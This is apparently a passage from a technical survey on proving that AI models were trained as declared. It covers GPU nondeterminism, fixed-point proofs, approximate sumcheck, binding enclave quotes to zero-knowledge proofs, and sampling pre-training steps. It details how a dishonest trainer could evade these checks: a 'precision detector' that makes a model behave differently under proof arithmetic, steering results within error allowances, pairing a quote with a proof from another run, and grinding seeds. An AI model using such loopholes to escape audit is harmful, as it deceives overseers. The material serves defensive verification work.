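Each entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU divides the terms among many threads and then combines their partial sums. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain that the order of addition depends on the number and size of the GPU's compute units and on delays in reading memory. They trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and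 the weights drifted further apart as training went on.

Rounding can also erase an update. BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so an update of 0.001 leaves a weight near 0.6 unchanged. Many training programs keep an FP32 copy of the weights for this reason. If a program does not, a proof in finer arithmetic will show the weight changing when it stayed the same on the GPU.

A dishonest Trainer could exploit the difference. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that bounds on a network's full-precision output do not guarantee anything about the floating-point output of the deployed network. Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026) list $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ as a "precision detector" because it gives 0 in FP32 and 1 in a 64-bit format. A model containing this expression could behave well in the proof's exact arithmetic and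 badly on an ordinary GPU.

### Fixed-point numbers and error allowances

The fixed scale $S$ that turns fractions into whole numbers appears twice in the product of two such numbers, so the circuit divides by $S$ once. In the notation of Akgül and colleagues:

$$\bar{x} = \lfloor Sx \rceil, \qquad \overline{xy} \approx \frac{\bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{S}$$

With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.500, a gradient of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.1 become 500, 200 and 100. Multiplying the gradient by the learning rate gives 20,000, and dividing by 1,000 gives 20. Subtracting 20 from 500 gives a new weight of 480, which represents 0.480.

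Negative numbers wrap around to the top of the field. *Bionetta* (2025), a system for proving small models on users' own devices, multiplies 0.2 by −0.3 in an example with a scale of 32 and a prime of 9,967. The two numbers become 6 and −10, and the field stores −10 as 9,957. Their product is −60. Dividing by 32 and rounding gives −2, which stands for −0.0625 instead of the correct −0.06. Without the division, the scale would grow with every multiplication until the numbers overflowed the field.

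The scale can change the settings too. With a scale of $2^{16}$, a learning rate of 0.0001 becomes 6.55 and rounds to 7, which represents a rate almost 7% higher than the declared one. The manifest should therefore state the rounded value.

One way to bridge the two kinds of arithmetic is to accept any result that is close enough. The update equation then becomes an interval for each weight:

$$\left|\theta_{t+1} - (\theta_t - \eta_t g_t)\right| \le \tau$$

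Akgül and colleagues build the allowance $\tau$ from a budget for fixed-point error and one other approximation term. If $\tau$ were 0.001 in the example, the proof would pass for any new weight from 0.479 to 0.481.

Small allowances for rounding error can add up over a run. Suppose the allowance $\tau$ is $2^{-16}$, about 0.000015, and the run has 10,000 steps. In an honest run, rounding errors fall in both directions and largely cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.001. A Trainer that always pushes a weight in the same direction can move it by 0.15. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.0001, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.0001, so the Trainer could alter each weight's step by about 15%, independently of the others. These figures ignore the effect of each change on later gradients, which could shrink or enlarge the drift.

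The circuit can remove the Trainer's freedom in rounding by accepting only the whole number that the rounding rule gives. *Sable* does this for every operation in a language model's forward pass, so each input has exactly one acceptable output.

If a proof allows a margin of error in every layer, the errors can grow within a single forward pass. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir (2026) proved that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that it computes exactly the same outputs but lets a cheating prover choose the result. The rewritten network has extra channels that normally carry zeros. Each layer doubles whatever is in them, and the last layer adds the result to the output. In a 20-layer network, the prover puts an error of 0.001, which is within the allowed margin, into an extra channel at the first layer. Eighteen doublings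 turn it into about 262, and a final weight of 0.15 turns that into a shift of about 40. Zamir takes −20 to 20 as a typical range for the scores, so this is enough to move a score from one extreme to the other.

Tests on ordinary models are more reassuring. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that accepts a model's output if every operation stays within a set error limit. The researchers attacked it on four well-known models. No attack succeeded when the limits were based on errors measured across four types of GPU. For Transformers, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case that floating-point rules permit. Up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-weight language model succeeded when the protocol used worst-case limits alone.

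The two results are compatible, because Zamir's prover designs the network, while the models in *TAO* were public and not built for the attack. A hospital that requires a well-known base model is therefore safer than one that lets the company supply its own. Neither result covers thousands of training steps, each with a new allowance for the Trainer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves a random sample of a language model's layers, leaves open even for inference how to bound the effect of such allowances on a whole network.

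### Training in the proof's own arithmetic

The most direct remedy is for the Trainer to run the whole-number version of the training program, which is the version proved, and release the weights it produces. There is then no second computation to reconcile, but the model differs from the one the original program would have produced.

*ZKBoost* rewrites the training algorithm for decision trees in fixed-point arithmetic and replaces the exponentials and logarithms with approximations that are easier to prove. The resulting models were within 1% of the accuracy of the floating-point version.

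Language models lose more. *Sable* defines a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, and requires the provider to serve that version. Its most likely next token matches the BF16 model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. About a third of that loss comes from storing two of the inputs to attention in 8 bits. On two newer Qwen models, scores on a general-knowledge exam and a set of maths problems stayed within 1.7 points of the BF16 versions. These figures are for inference with models already trained in floating point. Training would probably be harder to convert, because errors in one step carry into later ones.

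The trend towards smaller number formats may help. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a way to train in MXFP4, a format with 4-bit numbers in blocks that share a scale. Products of such short numbers have few digits, so FP32 can often add up a long list of them without rounding. *CertiSum* checks whether FP32 will round and, if so, uses slower, exact code. The weights were bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and for different ways of dividing the work, and training was often still faster than in BF16.

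An exact sum has the same value in a finite field as on the GPU, apart from a scale factor. A prover for this kind of training could therefore treat the matrix products as integer arithmetic. It would still have to reproduce the rounding elsewhere, such as in softmax, the optimizer and the conversion to 4 bits.

### Making the GPU run repeatable

Another remedy is to keep floating-point arithmetic but remove the variation between runs, so that an auditor who repeats a step gets the same bits. The auditor can then check the step by repeating it instead of verifying a proof. Removing the variation also helps in proving floating-point training, because a circuit can only encode a computation that has one definite answer.

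In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues had the Trainer record how it rounded so that an auditor using a different GPU could reproduce its results. The Trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to FP32, which removes most differences between GPUs because they first appear in the last few digits. Rounding fails when the two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the permitted values were whole numbers, for example, the Trainer's GPU might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor's computes 2.5001 and would round to 3. The Trainer logs "down", so the auditor rounds down to 2 as well.

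The Trainer logs a rounding direction for the auditor to copy only when its own result is far enough from a permitted value. Otherwise, copying the direction could give the auditor a different answer. For example, if the Trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who gets 1.9999 and also rounds down will get 1.

Both parties hash their saved weights into a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they search down the tree to find the first step where they disagree, and a judge needs to examine only that part of the run.

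The group tested this on ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and on fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log used about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50, although the auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions in each step. When the group rounded more coarsely, the auditor needed none.

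The log gives the Trainer a little freedom. If the Trainer knows which GPU the auditor has, it can find values near a rounding boundary and choose the rounding that leads to the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is too little to plant a particular backdoor, because the Trainer must still use the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Their scheme catches a dishonest run if at least one of the auditors is honest. As with any repeated run, the hospital and the company would have to agree on an auditor to trust with both the data and the weights.

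Newer systems make the log unnecessary by fixing the arithmetic. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes a deterministic program, which gives the same result each time on one machine, from a bitwise reproducible one, which gives the same result on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most training software provides only determinism. *OPEN-1B* comes with a tool that lets an auditor repeat any step of its pretraining run on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end. It also cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for code that fixes the order of sums, compared with NVIDIA's own library.

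### Proving the floating-point rules themselves

A circuit can include the rounding. To add two floating-point numbers, it compares their exponents, shifts the smaller number to line up the digits, adds, shifts the result back into the standard form and rounds it. The proof needs range checks or lookups to show that each step was done correctly. Adding two fixed-point numbers takes a single field operation.

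*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares whole-number and floating-point proofs for Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 48 blocks of layers. Proving the main matrix products of one block for a single token took 95 seconds in whole numbers. In floating point it would take an estimated 33.9 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long, and use roughly 73 to 139 times as much memory. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days for that token, and a training step processes hundreds or thousands of tokens and also has a backward pass. The estimate relies on one general-purpose implementation of floating-point proofs. Circuits designed for BF16 could be much faster, but they would have to improve on it enormously to cover a whole training run.

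The circuit must also add the terms in the same order as the GPU. Manufacturers do not fully document how their matrix units round and add, so *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reconstructs this behaviour by testing the units. If the reconstruction is wrong in one rare case, an honest Trainer will be unable to prove a correct step.

### Proving that a result is approximately right

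The remaining option is to prove the weaker statement that the claimed result is within some distance of the exact one. Sumcheck is a protocol that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim at one random point. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to real and complex numbers. The messages have the same form as in the exact version, but the Verifier accepts each one if the two sides of the check agree to within a tolerance $\delta$.

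A false polynomial now only has to come close to the true one at the random point, rather than equal it. Suppose the Trainer's claimed sum is too high by 1. It can send a polynomial that exceeds the true one by $X^2$, because $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$ accounts for the whole error. If the Verifier then picks 0.3, the remaining error is only 0.09. In a finite field, an error is either zero or not, so the Trainer can't shrink it gradually. When the Verifier picks real numbers between 0 and 1, this strategy typically shrinks the error by a factor of about $10^{26}$ over 30 rounds.

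Bitan and colleagues bound how much any such strategy can achieve. If the claimed sum is wrong by more than $\Delta$, the chance that the Verifier accepts is at most

$$\frac{vd}{n} + 2^v\left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c_d}$$

Here $v$ is the number of rounds, $d$ the degree of the polynomials and $n$ the number of points the Verifier can pick from. The constant $c_d$ is about $2d$ for complex numbers. The first term also appears in exact sumcheck. The second term is small only if the error $\Delta$ that the Verifier is meant to catch is far larger than the tolerance $\delta$. For polynomials of degree 2, each extra round widens the necessary gap by about four bits.

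In the worked example, two hospitals hold two lists of about a billion numbers, and their owner wants to prove that the products of matching entries sum to nearly zero. $\Delta$ must be $2^{111}$ times $\delta$ for a false claim to fail half the time, and $2^{227}$ times $\delta$ for its chance of acceptance to fall below one in a billion.

An honest Trainer's claim must be accurate to within $\delta$. A GPU sum with an error of one ten-millionth would therefore pass only if the Verifier set $\Delta$ to about $10^{26}$, which would guarantee nothing useful. So the Trainer has to recompute the sum with far more digits than the GPU used, and the Verifier can then compare the GPU's result with the accurate one. Bitan and colleagues point out that two extra 64-bit words can hold 111 more digits and that ordinary floating-point hardware can do the recomputation, which may still be faster than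 arithmetic in a large field.

Their protocol proves single sums, and they left open how to extend it to whole computations and how to commit to approximate values. Das, Gupta and colleagues solved the first problem for circuits that add and multiply complex numbers in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (November 2026). An honest prover always passes if the claimed output is within $\Delta_0$ of the exact one, and any prover fails with high probability if the output is off by more than a larger distance $\Delta$. There is no guarantee for errors between $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta$.

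The proof works back from the output to the input, one layer at a time. Each layer leaves two claims about the next, which the Verifier combines with a random multiplier. Das and colleagues choose all the random values from the unit circle in the complex plane, where a polynomial with a large error is unlikely to be small at a random point. They set the thresholds in the opposite direction, starting from the input, so that an output error above $\Delta$ will probably still be visible at the last check despite the rounding along the way. They also give a zero-knowledge version.

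The number of digits their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. Each gate combines only two values, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 13 layers of gates, and a training step for a 32-layer Transformer would take thousands. Softmax and square roots would need approximations built from additions and multiplications. The paper contains proofs and operation counts but no timings of a working prover. Neither protocol is practical for training yet, though Das and colleagues removed the main theoretical obstacle within a year of the first paper.

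### What the Verifier can infer about the GPU run

A proof concerns only the numbers, so what it implies about the GPU run depends on how the Trainer handled the difference between the proved arithmetic and the GPU's.

| Approach | What valid evidence establishes | What follows for the GPU run |
|---|---|---|
| Train in floating point, then prove a whole-number version | The proved weights follow from the whole-number steps | Nothing definite about the GPU's weights, which may differ |
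| Accept results within an allowance | Each step is close to the declared one | The GPU's weights can be the proved ones, but the Trainer may have steered them within the allowance |
| Train in the proof's arithmetic | The released weights are the exact result of the declared program | Any GPU that ran the program correctly got the same bits |
| Repeat the run, with fixed arithmetic or a rounding log | The declared floating-point program gives these weights | The GPU's results were right, if the Verifier trusts the auditor |
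| Prove the floating-point rules | The weights follow from the declared rounding and order of sums | The GPU's results were right, bit for bit |
| Prove approximate claims | Each claimed result is within a stated distance of the exact one | The GPU's results were close, if the Verifier also compares them with the proved values |

The first row describes most existing provers for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that a proof of a replay covers only the replayed computation. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the company can deliver the replayed weights and discard the ones the GPU produced. The hospital then has a proof about the model it receives and doesn't need one about the floating-point run.

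The delivered weights must still match the last commitment in the proof. If the company wants to deliver them in BF16, it must round each weight once more, and a short additional proof can cover that rounding.

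## Joining an attestation and a proof into one certificate

A proof of training shows that the committed weights follow from the committed data, but it does not identify the programs that read the data. A quote identifies the program, but a Verifier who relies on it for the arithmetic has to trust the chip. In October 2025, Akgül and colleagues published Verifiable Fine-Tuning (VFT), a system that produces a proof and can add a quote. They specify the proof in detail but not how to link the quote to it. Without that link, a Trainer can combine a proof from one run with a quote from another.

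### What a VFT proof covers

Before training, the Trainer publishes the Merkle root $c_D$ of the dataset, the hash $h_0$ of the starting weights, and the hash $h_\Pi$ of the manifest. A notary, such as a public registry, can record these values so that the Trainer cannot change the rules after seeing the results. Besides the usual settings, the manifest lists the admissible licences, the version of the preprocessing code, the position and rank of the LoRA matrices, and the approximation errors that the circuit tolerates.

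The Trainer then draws batches in one of two ways. In public sampling, it publishes a seed and supplies a Merkle path for each record, and the Verifier uses the seed to work out which records belong in each batch. In private sampling, it keeps the seed and the record numbers secret and proves that every record it used is under the root. Private sampling is safer for patient data. VFT's record hashes cover the text and its tags but, as printed, include no salt, so a Verifier who saw the Merkle paths could test guesses about a patient's record.

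For each LoRA step, the Trainer proves that the batch was admissible and that the gradient and the AdamW update are correct within the allowed error. The circuit checks its constants, such as the learning-rate schedule, against the manifest. It also enforces quotas for each epoch:

$$\sum_t M e_t \le \gamma$$

Here $e_t$ marks each record in batch $t$ with a 1 and every other record with a 0, $M$ sorts the records into categories, and $\gamma$ lists the ceilings. The hospital's cap sets the ceiling for medical items at 500 in an epoch of 10,000. An auditor can also ask the Trainer to reveal a total, such as the number of medical tokens, without learning which records contributed to it.

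Each step proof includes digests of the weights before and after the step, and the Trainer folds all the step proofs into a final proof.

The optional enclave runs on Intel SGX or Arm CCA. It contains the sampler and the front end, which sets up LoRA training and passes the resulting numbers to the prover. When the enclave starts, it produces a quote that covers the hash of this code and the manifest's constants, such as the LoRA ranks and optimizer settings.

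### Proving times without a model size

Akgül and colleagues measured the following results with texts of 2,048 tokens. They proved the steps on a server with up to four 80-gigabyte GPUs and verified the final proof on a laptop. The times for 10,000 steps are the time per step multiplied by 10,000.

| | LoRA rank 8 | LoRA rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one step | 16.8 s | 31.2 s |
| Proving 10,000 steps one after another | about 47 hours | about 87 hours |
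| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Verifying the final proof | 181 ms | 183 ms |
| Increase in perplexity from the proof's arithmetic | 2.2% | 2.9% |

Folding 10,000 step proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and the final proof was 4.1 megabytes. Private sampling raised the time per step at rank 8 from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds, and doubling the text length raised it to 40 seconds. When the group altered the learning rate or one of AdamW's constants during a run, the proof failed. Running the front end and sampler in an enclave added 3% to 6% to the running time, mostly from switching in and out of it.

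The 47 hours is the time needed to prove the steps one after another on one server. A Trainer with ten such servers could finish in about five hours. The paper treats 10,000 steps as one epoch, but one pass over its main training set of 200,000 pairs, in batches of 64, takes only 3,125 steps. Proving those one after another at rank 8 would take about 15 hours.

These times are hard to interpret because the group does not report the size of the base model. In their November 2026 review, Xia and colleagues list the size as "not reported". They list VFT's times beside VeriLoRA's much longer times for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but warn that the two are not directly comparable.

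The reported batch size and proving time suggest the model was small. A batch of 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each contains about 131,000 tokens, so proving it in 16.8 seconds would mean handling about 7,800 tokens per second for the forward and backward passes together. The fastest prover in Xia and colleagues' list handles 53 tokens per second for the forward pass alone, on a 31-billion-weight model and one GPU. If proving speed falls in proportion to model size, four GPUs running at that prover's efficiency could match VFT's rate only for a model of well under a billion weights. The timings might also cover less than a full batch.

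VFT's cost formula has one term for the trainable weights and another for attention, but none for multiplying the activations by the frozen weights, which LoRA still requires. Either the formula is incomplete or the circuit leaves out part of the computation, and an auditor would need to see the circuit to know which.

### How a quote can accompany the wrong proof

VFT's enclave produces its quote at start-up, before the final weights exist, so the quote cannot identify them. Akgül and colleagues write that the quote and the proof combine into a "verifiable property card", but they give no rule for checking that both come from the same run.

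Suppose the company starts the approved enclave on Monday, obtains a quote and stops the run after a few minutes. On Tuesday it trains outside the enclave, on the same dataset and under the same manifest, with a sampling seed picked to suit itself. Tuesday's run stays within the cap and its arithmetic is correct, so the company can produce a valid proof. It then sends the auditor Monday's quote with Tuesday's proof. Both pass their own checks and match the manifest, but the enclave did not choose the batches used to train the delivered weights.

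The remedy is to request a quote at the end of the run and put the results in REPORTDATA, the 64-byte field for the program's own data. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this in PAL\*M, where the enclave finishes the job and hashes the outputs before it requests a quote. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the same pattern to AI agents by including a hash of the agent's input and response in the attestation. A dishonest program could put any hash in the field, so the Verifier can rely on the hash only because the program that computes it is public and the measurement identifies that program.

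A quote for a VFT run needs to cover six values:

$$\text{REPORTDATA} = H(h_\Pi \,\|\, c_D \,\|\, h_0 \,\|\, r \,\|\, B \,\|\, h_T)$$

The new values are a random run number $r$ that the auditor issues before training, a running hash $B$ of the batches that the enclave chose, and the hash $h_T$ of the final weights. The proof must use the same six values as its public values. VFT's public values do not include a run number, so its circuit would need a small addition.

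The table shows what a Trainer could do if the quote left out one of these values.

| Missing value | What the Trainer could do |
|---|---|
| Manifest hash | Attach a quote from a run with looser rules |
| Dataset root | Attach a quote from a run on different data |
| Starting weights | Attach a quote from a run that began with another model |
| Run number | Complete many runs in private and submit only the best |
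| Batch record | Let the enclave draw one set of batches and train on another |
| Final weights | Attach the quote to a different model |

The batch record matters because VFT does the arithmetic outside the enclave. The enclave receives the final weights from a machine that the Trainer controls, and it would hash any weights it was given. The quote establishes that the approved sampler chose the batches recorded in $B$, and the proof establishes that each step used its recorded batch and that the final weights result from those steps.

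### One name for the weights and one for the data

The quote and the proof can only match if both compute these hashes in the same way. VFT defines the digest of the weights in two incompatible ways:

$$h_t = H(\theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{t+1} = H(h_t \,\|\, H(\Delta_t) \,\|\, \eta_t \,\|\, \text{meta}_t)$$

The plain digest on the left is a hash of the weights alone. The chained digest on the right combines the previous digest with the update $\Delta_t$, the learning rate, and a record that includes the step number and a commitment to the batch. Two different runs that end with identical weights would have the same plain digest but different chained digests.

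A hospital that receives the weights can hash them and compare the result with the plain digest. It cannot recompute the chained digest without a record of every step, but that digest also commits to the order of the updates and the batches used to compute them. A certificate can include both, with the plain digest as $h_T$ and the chained digest as $B$. The proof must then show that both refer to the same final weights.

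The quote and the proof can also contain different hashes of the same dataset. VFT hashes data with a function designed for circuits, because standard functions such as SHA-256 take many more operations to prove. An enclave would normally use a standard function. If the quote contained a SHA-256 hash and the proof contained a root from the other function, an auditor could not tell whether they referred to the same records. In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues solve a similar problem with a technique they call measurement binding. The enclave reads the dataset once, computes both hashes and puts them in one quote.

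Balan and colleagues also propose joining separate proofs through shared commitments, so that each stage of an AI pipeline takes the previous stage's output as its input. In 2025, they knew of no complete pipeline that did this.

### The acceptance procedure

With these definitions, the auditor accepts the run only if it passes five checks:

1. The manifest hash, dataset root and starting-weights hash match the ones the notary recorded before training. The auditor issued the run number for this run and has not already accepted a certificate with it.
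2. The quote has a valid signature, acceptable firmware versions and debug mode off, and its measurement is that of the approved program.
3. The hash of the six values equals the contents of REPORTDATA.
4. The proof verifies when the auditor enters the same six values as its public values.
5. Whoever receives the weights hashes them and gets $h_T$.

In the fourth check, the auditor must not read the public values from the Trainer's proof file. Otherwise, a proof from Tuesday's run would verify against Tuesday's values, and the auditor would miss that they differ from those in the quote. The fifth check is easy to forget because VFT's printed verification routine ends by returning the final digest without comparing it to anything.

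*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) binds the attestation and the proof in both directions. In this system, software agents prove facts about private values to each other, for example that a client's order is below a limit. The enclave puts a hash of the committed value, the rule, a nonce and the requested action in its attestation. The prover then uses a hash of the attestation to compute the proof's random challenges, so the proof fails if anyone presents it with a different attestation.

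The attestation must be made before the proof, because it cannot contain the hash of a proof that depends on it. In VFT, the Trainer could still prove the steps during the run and add the hash of the quote only when it folds them into the final proof. For training, this second binding probably adds less than the first. If the quote and the proof already share all six values, any other valid proof with those values proves the same statement about the same weights. The second binding mainly stops the Trainer from later replacing the quote with one from another approved machine.

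Gopalakrishna implemented the scheme with a mock attestation authority whose signing key anyone could derive. The tests therefore show that the checks work together, but they don't measure security against someone who controls the hardware. They also exposed a problem in an early version. The prover always included an attestation, but the verifier expected one only if it had a rule about the prover's measurement, so every proof failed when there was no such rule.

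The fix was to let the verifier choose its method based on whether an attestation is present, while a separate signed rule specifies whether one is required. A training certificate needs the same separation, or a Trainer could avoid the enclave's checks by leaving out the attestation. The manifest can contain the requirement and the approved measurement. The enclave should then load the manifest's hash after launch, because if the hash were part of the measured image, the measurement would depend on the manifest that contains it.

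### What the enclave adds when the proof already checks the rules

Akgül and colleagues describe the enclave as an enforcer of settings and data policy, but their proof already covers both, so the start-up quote's list of constants is redundant for a finished run. Checking the list can still catch an honest mistake in the settings before the Trainer spends days on training and proving.

The enclave has a clearer advantage in timing. A sampler in the enclave can reject the 501st medical item before the model trains on it. VFT can issue a proof after each epoch, but its quota check covers the whole epoch, and proving lags behind training. With serial proving at rank 8, an auditor would learn of a violation in a 10,000-step epoch about two days after the epoch began.

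The enclave could also keep the records secret from the Trainer, which the proof cannot do. Zero knowledge protects the private inputs from the Verifier, but whoever computes the proof needs them in readable form. If the company runs the prover on an ordinary server, it can read the hospital's records there, even if the hospital released its key only to an approved enclave.

The VFT paper is inconsistent about what happens inside the enclave. In one passage, the enclave attests that the private inputs were produced inside it, but in the description of the experiments, activations and gradients remain outside the enclave "unless otherwise noted". These could both be true if the enclave produced the values and then exported them, but exporting them would still expose the records. VFT starts from a public model and freezes its embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers.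 Anyone who sees the activations entering the first layer can therefore look them up in that table and recover the text.

The sampler, the training computation and the prover must all run in protected memory, including on the GPU, to keep the records hidden from the Trainer. The hardware for this exists. PAL\*M already fine-tunes models on a protected H100, and VFT's peak memory of 24 to 38 gigabytes would fit on that card. But the 3% to 6% overhead is for an enclave containing only the front end and sampler, so it does not show the overhead of also protecting the training computation and prover.

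Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training reveals the model's architecture and training method to the Verifier, because the circuit encodes them. If a Trainer wants to keep these secret, they suggest that a regulator verify the proof privately and issue the Trainer a certificate, so nobody has to publish the proof.

An enclave can also provide evidence about where the committed data came from. A proof ties its statement to a committed value but doesn't tie that value to the original records, which Gopalakrishna calls the "source-integrity gap". A program in an enclave can open an encrypted connection to the hospital's server, fetch the records and compute the dataset root itself. The measured program must include the key or certificate that identifies the hospital's server, or the Trainer could redirect the connection to its own server. The host can still delay or block the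 traffic. The hospital can achieve the same result by signing its records, so this method is most useful for data from a third party that will serve records but not sign them.

### Choosing a favourable seed

In private sampling, VFT generates the record numbers from a secret value that the Trainer never reveals. The proof shows that the chosen records are under the root and within the quotas, but not that the secret value was random, so the Trainer can pick a value that selects records it prefers. Akgül and colleagues do not include this attack among the six ways they list for a Trainer to cheat.

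Suppose the dataset contains 2,000 medical records, and the company particularly wants to train on 200 of them. A fair draw of 500 records would include about 50 of the 200. If the company tries a million seeds, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer, it can expect to find one whose draw includes close to 80. The run would still respect the cap, and the proof would still be valid.

The order of the batches also matters. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who disrupts training by reordering the batches without changing the data. A Trainer would normally want a better model, but could use the same freedom for other purposes. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider a Trainer who must retrain a model without a record that its owner has withdrawn. The Trainer can pick batches that leave out the record but produce nearly the same gradients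 as batches that contain it. An enclave does not prevent this if the Trainer supplies its seed. Wang and colleagues note that two earlier systems for verifying such retraining, one with TEEs and one with zero-knowledge proofs, did not prevent it either.

Several schemes derive the seed from the dataset so that the Trainer cannot choose it directly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) does this, as does *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which hashes the dataset's Merkle root, repeatedly if it needs more random bits. The Trainer can still influence the seed by changing the data. Adding a space to one record or reordering the records gives a new root and therefore a new seed. The Trainer can try a million such changes unless someone else has fixed the dataset's exact contents and order.

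A safer seed depends on a value that nobody can predict until the Trainer has committed to the data. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes this value from the previous block of a blockchain. In the hospital's case, the auditor's run number $r$ can be used instead. To keep the batch selection secret from the auditor, the company first commits to a secret value $a$. The auditor then sends $r$, and the seed is $H(a \,\|\, r)$. The circuit checks that the Trainer used the committed $a$ and drew every batch from this seed. Wang and colleagues use a more general tool, a verifiable random function, whose output can be computed only by the holder of a secret key but checked by anyone.

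A proof can therefore provide secret and unbiased sampling without an enclave, although VFT's proof does not. None of these methods helps if the dataset contains near-copies of a withdrawn record, because a fair draw can select a copy. Wang and colleagues propose a separate proof that flags records whose effect on the model is too similar to the withdrawn record's.

An enclave can generate the seed with less overhead, and it can hide the seed from both the Trainer and the Verifier. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each update. Noise makes the model less accurate, so a Trainer has a reason to weaken it, reuse it or make it predictable. In their system, an enclave on the CPU generates the noise and holds the other trusted randomness, while ordinary GPUs compute the gradients. The system added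 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models, including the enclave's checks on the GPUs' work. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of proving such training in zero knowledge at more than a thousandfold, even for models with 10 million weights.

Hiding the seed also makes it harder to abandon unfavourable runs. With the seed $H(a \,\|\, r)$, the company can list all its batches as soon as it receives $r$. If it dislikes them, it can report a crash and ask for a new run number, so the auditor has to count the requests. If the seed stays inside an enclave, the company cannot see the batches in advance, but it can still restart the enclave, hoping for better batches. The approved program should therefore compute the seed from $r$ and a secret that survives restarts, so that a restarted run draws the same batches.

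## Proving a sample of steps or only the result

A certificate like VFT's needs a proof of every training step, so the Trainer's work grows with the length of the run. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, proving every step is far beyond any current prover. A Trainer can avoid most of the work in two ways. It can commit to every step but prove only the ones that the Verifier later picks at random, with some chance that cheating goes unnoticed. Or it can prove something about only the finished model, but that doesn't show how the Trainer made it.

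### Committing to a whole pre-training run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a sampling scheme for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The Verifier in this scheme is a regulator interested in computing power. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about $10^{25}$ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used $10^{26}$ until it was revoked in 2025. Both relied on companies to report their own totals. The paper's worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, with an assumed training budget of $100 million.

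The scheme has five stages:

1. Before training, the Trainer publishes one hash that covers the dataset's Merkle root, the root of the starting weights and the hash of a specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the number formats and the order of additions.
2. The Verifier picks random records from the committed dataset. The Trainer runs one full step on them and proves it, which shows that it can really run the program it specified.
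3. At every later step, the GPUs hash six tensors (arrays of numbers) in each layer: the layer's input and output, and four results from attention. The Trainer adds these hashes to a chain in which every link includes the one before.
4. When the chain is complete, the Verifier signs the last link. It then reveals a random seed to which it committed before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the Trainer must prove.
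5. For each chosen step, the Trainer reloads the stored weights and repeats the computation. It proves that the chosen values match the published hashes and follow from the specification.

The order of the last three stages is essential because a Trainer that knew the seed in advance could compute the chosen parts honestly and cheat everywhere else.

The specification is a private input, and the same public program checks the proofs for any specification. The Verifier can therefore learn little about the architecture beyond the number of layers and the model's approximate size, whereas an ordinary proof of training reveals more.

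The proofs cover the GPU's own arithmetic, which multiplies BF16 numbers and adds the products in FP32. The prover is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove the execution of any program. It has eight special circuits for training operations. The circuit for one multiplication and addition takes an estimated 90 constraints (small equations that the proof must satisfy). Without it, the virtual machine would need about 1,000 processor cycles for the same operation. Because rounding depends on the order of addition, the Verifier cannot use sumcheck, which checks a whole matrix product at one random point. Instead, the circuit recomputes the chosen entries term by term in the GPU's order, so the GPUs have to run deterministically.

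One copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping 100 steps takes 81 terabytes and keeping 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. If the seed arrives only at the end, the Trainer must either store everything or be able to recreate any step exactly from a checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that divides the run into windows, each with its own seed. The Trainer answers the challenges for each window before deleting that window's data. If the Trainer cannot produce a chosen value, the Verifier has to reject the run, because drawing a replacement would let the Trainer hide any value by claiming to have lost it.

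### What the sample catches and misses

If a fraction $f$ of the entries in a matrix is wrong and the Verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is

$$P_{\text{miss}} = (1-f)^k$$

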